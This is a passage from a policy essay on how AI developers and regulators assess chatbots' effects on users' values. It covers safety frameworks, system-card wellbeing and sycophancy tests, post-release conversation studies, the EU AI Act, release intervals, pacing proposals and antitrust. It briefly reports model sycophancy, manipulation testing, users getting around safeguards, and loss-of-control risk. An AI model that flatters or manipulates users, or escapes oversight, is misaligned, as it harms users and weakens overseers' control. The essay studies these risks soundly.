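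The thresholds can affect what a company does. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Staff had reached that conclusion only the night before. In November, Anthropic's chief executive explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Both decisions concerned hazards the companies already knew how to test for.

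Manipulation is the listed hazard closest to a value impact, and the one developers are least sure how to handle. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four main risks. The company stopped tracking it in April 2025, then included "harmful manipulation" in its 2026 framework, probably because European rules name it. OpenAI has set no risk levels for manipulation and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. Google has a threshold, which it calls exploratory, for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and are likely to cause severe harm as a result.

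Google DeepMind (2026) has tested AI manipulation on people. Researchers measured participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, a model steered less explicitly, or no AI. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and looked at what participants did. The group without AI is an advantage over the OpenAI and MIT trial of ChatGPT, which had no such group. But the method tests for intended influence, and a friendly chatbot could change what people expect from their friends without any attempt to persuade them.

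### Wellbeing tests in system cards

Companies also test for less catastrophic harms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, covers user wellbeing, bias and the company's usage rules. Some of the models' responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse. Anthropic dealt with most of this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that its claude.ai website gives the model. It released Fable 5 before addressing the rest, which it planned to do when training later models. A new system prompt is quick to write and easy to revise, but it does not protect people who use the model through another company's app.

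The next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but Anthropic found that it did about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations. Claude Opus 5, released in July between Mythos 5.1 and its predecessor, performed about as well as the model before it on wellbeing, child safety and bias (Anthropic).

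These tests score what a model writes, which a company can check in days, but value impacts happen to users, often over months. The closest test to a measure of value impacts is the sycophancy score, which Anthropic publishes alongside its results on suicide and self-harm. A model that flatters people may leave them less willing to hear criticism from others, but the score measures only how much the model flatters.

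Managers can still choose to delay a release because of a concern about values. OpenAI promised in 2025 to treat a model's personality as a possible reason to block its release, and Anthropic says it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. But none of the three frameworks sets a threshold for emotional reliance, lost skills or changed expectations, so outsiders cannot tell when a company has exceeded its own limits.

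### Measurement after release

Developers have learned more about values by studying conversations with models already on sale. As with the genome project's ethics grants, the technology's makers pay for this research, but here the researchers work inside the company and can see data that no university could.

For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic took 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept about 308,000 in which the answer involved some judgement. A language model picked out the values Claude expressed, so that staff did not have to read people's chats. The model identified 3,307 values, most commonly practical ones such as helpfulness and professionalism. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28% of the conversations, reframed them in 7% and strongly resisted them in 3%.

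Those figures describe the model's values, and they would be the same whether users kept their own views or went on to adopt Claude's. The study could reveal unexpected behaviour in the model, such as expressions of "dominance" that probably arose because users had got around its safeguards, but showing a value impact would have required following the users.

Anthropic's Economic Index measures what people use Claude for. In the first study, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) matched more than four million conversations to a US government list of the tasks that make up each occupation. People used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, but for at least three-quarters of the tasks in only about 4%. In 57% of cases people worked with the model, for example by asking it to check a draft, and in 43% they mostly handed the task over.

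Over about eight months to September 2025, the share of conversations in which users gave Claude a whole task rose from 27% to 39%. This might be an early sign that people expect to do less of their own work. It could also mean that the model improved, or that the newer users were programmers with tasks that are easy to delegate. Interviewing a few hundred of these users, then interviewing them again a year later, would help separate these explanations.

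*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closest to measuring a value impact. It examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that an exchange will distort a person's beliefs, lead them to value judgements that are not really their own, or get them to act against their own values. In one pattern, users asked Claude to write personal messages and apparently sent them word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but a service with 100 million conversations a day (a hypothetical figure) could still have tens of thousands of them.

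The rate rose over the period studied, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, much as they had liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. A developer that trains or selects models by user approval may strengthen this effect. However, the study measured only the potential for disempowerment, and the researchers could not follow users to see whether they later regretted what they did. The rise might also reflect changes in who uses Claude or how much they tell it.

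All these measurements came after wide use had begun. They could still give early warning about the next model if the company repeated them during a small release and compared the results with the previous model's. If the disempowerment rate rose from 0.5 to 1 per 1,000 conversations, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 cases instead of 50, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. A popular chatbot could have 100,000 conversations in an hour.

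### Values in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI also states what it wants its models to value. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover.

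This is a statement of aims, not a prediction of how the models will affect their users. A model can follow the document perfectly and still have an unwelcome effect. For example, a chatbot might respond with care to a lonely person every evening. Each reply may be kind and honest, yet after a year the person may see less of their friends. The value of human agency counts against encouraging dependence, but OpenAI would still need to find out how often dependence will occur and how to notice it.

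OpenAI could turn each value into a prediction. For human agency, it might predict before a release that people who use the model for a year will still make most decisions about their relationships without asking it, and survey researchers could then check. If the prediction failed, OpenAI would learn that good behaviour in single conversations had not been enough to preserve users' agency, which it could not learn by comparing the model's answers with the Model Spec.

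### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer than any of the companies' frameworks to requiring an assessment of values. Under Article 27, certain organisations must assess how a high-risk AI system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm those people could suffer, and what the organisation will do if that harm occurs. They must also report the result to a regulator.

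The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The developer of the underlying model has no such duty. A state school that uses a model to mark exams must consider its pupils' rights, but nobody has to assess the pupils' use of the same model to write essays, because that is not a high-risk use under the act.

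The act as passed applied this duty from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) cites the package as a sign that Europe's attempt to write lasting rules for AI may already be weakening.

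Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which began in August 2025. Those whose models are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce it, and most of the leading companies have signed a code of practice that explains how. Under the code, developers must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also consider others, such as risks to public mental health, privacy and democratic processes. Public mental health could cover the attachment people formed to GPT-4o, but OpenAI's published list contains only the four compulsory risks.

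Whether the code leads companies to look further will depend on how the Commission enforces it. Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European policymakers, academics and other specialists in 2024 and found a consensus that enforcement would matter more than the law's exact scope. They also found that these experts wanted more participation by citizens but thought it less likely. The sample was small and included hardly anyone from industry, though people in companies might well have agreed about enforcement.

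### How long the intervals are

A developer has to finish any assessment in the time between one model and the next. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, with Fable 5.1 in between, so the average gap between releases was about 11 weeks. An 18-month OTA study would have spanned about seven such gaps.

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, because the government has also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for nearly three weeks.

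Amodei has proposed a different kind of wait, in which a company could not use a much stronger model to improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training it. He wants the law to require this so that AI cannot speed up its own development beyond people's ability to supervise it. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to work on security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate what these measures achieve (Lifland, 2026, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

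| Interval | Length | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Full OTA study | 18 months or more | Advice to Congress |
| Average gap between Claude Fable versions, June to November 2026 | About 11 weeks | Replacement of one model by the next |
| Access under the US framework | Up to 30 days | Government testing before release |
| Anthropic's voluntary wait | 14 days | Use of a new model in capabilities research |
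| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days | The same, for all frontier developers |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks | Arrival of dangerous capabilities, by a median of 2 to 3 days |

The trial of emotional dependence on ChatGPT asked people to use it for 28 days. A trial that long would just fit into the 30 days of government access, with no time to recruit participants or analyse the answers, and would not fit into Anthropic's 14 days. Neither waiting period stops a company from releasing a model to the public. They would help assessors of value impacts only indirectly, by giving people longer with one generation of models before the next arrives.

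Waiting periods may not add much time. Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay these by about two and four weeks, respectively. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their similarity doesn't independently confirm them, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large.

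The six-week training delay achieves even less because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly above two to three days. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two". The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), finds the 14-day offer almost absurdly small. Even if six more generations of Claude separated the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous system, the waits would total only 84 days. However, the 14-day wait is an experiment, and it may at least show whether a company can keep to such a rule.

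### Whether models or institutions set the pace

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories see how quickly models improve before the public does, and many would lose money if their companies slowed down. But working on a technology every day may lead people to overestimate how soon it will affect everyone else.

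Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect slower effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. A hospital that buys a better model still has to retrain its staff, change its records and decide who is liable for mistakes. The early Economic Index figures fit this view, since very few occupations used Claude for most of their tasks.

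If they are right, assessors have years to study how AI affects medicine or the courts. The argument is weaker for private life, where people can ask a chatbot for advice about a marriage without anyone's approval. ChatGPT's weekly users doubled within 2025, and some people became attached to GPT-4o within months. Value impacts in friendship, family and schoolwork can therefore become entrenched while organisations are still deciding which AI products to buy.

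The employees' letter expressed worry about how fast AI develops, while the essay by Kapoor and colleagues described how fast it changes society. Both could be right. Researchers might then have time to study an effect properly, but the model they studied would be several versions out of date when they finished. They could reduce this problem by studying features that persist from one model to the next, such as constant availability and a tendency to agree.

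If governments act too early, they may entrench weak measures, but if they wait for better evidence, people may come to harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evidence dilemma", which Xavier (2026) summarises in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*. Collingridge worried mainly about technology becoming entrenched, but rules can too. For example, the 180-day limit in the American email law of 1986 lasted for decades after people began to keep their old messages. Xavier suggests controls with triggers fixed in advance and a review every three or six months, which would let a government correct a poor rule sooner.

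### Competition and the antitrust suit

A developer that spends three months on an assessment may lose customers to one that does not. Partly for this reason, Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It had previously committed to certain safeguards regardless of what its competitors did, but it now separates the measures it will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry. It thinks that if only the careful companies paused, the least careful would determine the pace of development. GovAI's analysts would rather a company admit its limits than maintain commitments it would not honour, but they say the net effect of the change depends on how Anthropic and its rivals behave.

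Google makes a similar allowance. When it judges whether a release is acceptably safe, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and less protected, since its own release would then add little risk. This reasoning is correct for a single decision, but if every company follows it, the least protected model on the market lowers the standard for the rest.

Amodei thinks competition can also raise standards, because good employees prefer responsible companies and rivals then copy the practices that attracted them. That may work for practices that job applicants can see and care about. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf doubts that the industry should decide its own pace, and points out that Anthropic is ahead and preparing to go public. A slowdown that preserved the current order would benefit the company in the lead. This is a good reason to have someone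 else set the rule, but it does not show that a slower pace would be a mistake.

Companies could slow down together, as the biologists did in 1974, but competitors that do so face a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

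The subscribers have a point, since customers lose something when competitors agree to improve their products more slowly. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Such guidance could clarify that companies may share the results of a study on emotional dependence without agreeing on release dates. A waiting period set by law would go further, because each company would be obeying the government and wouldn't need an agreement with its rivals.

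### The cost of waiting

Early limits also delay benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a general delay of a few months could lead to many deaths, so an assessor would need a very good reason to request one for studying AI's effects on friendship.

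The cost of a delay depends heavily on what the developer delays. Suppose a new model is worth $2 a month to each of ten million users, and one of its features might cause the $34 million mistake from the messaging example. Holding back the whole model for a month would cost $20 million, which is worthwhile only if the delay has more than a 59% chance of preventing the mistake. If the feature accounts for 10 cents of the $2, holding back that feature alone would cost $1 million, and a 3% chance would be enough. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of the study.

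However, the developer has to pick the right feature to assess. OpenAI expected GPT-4o's humanlike voice to make people more dependent, but its later trial did not support this.
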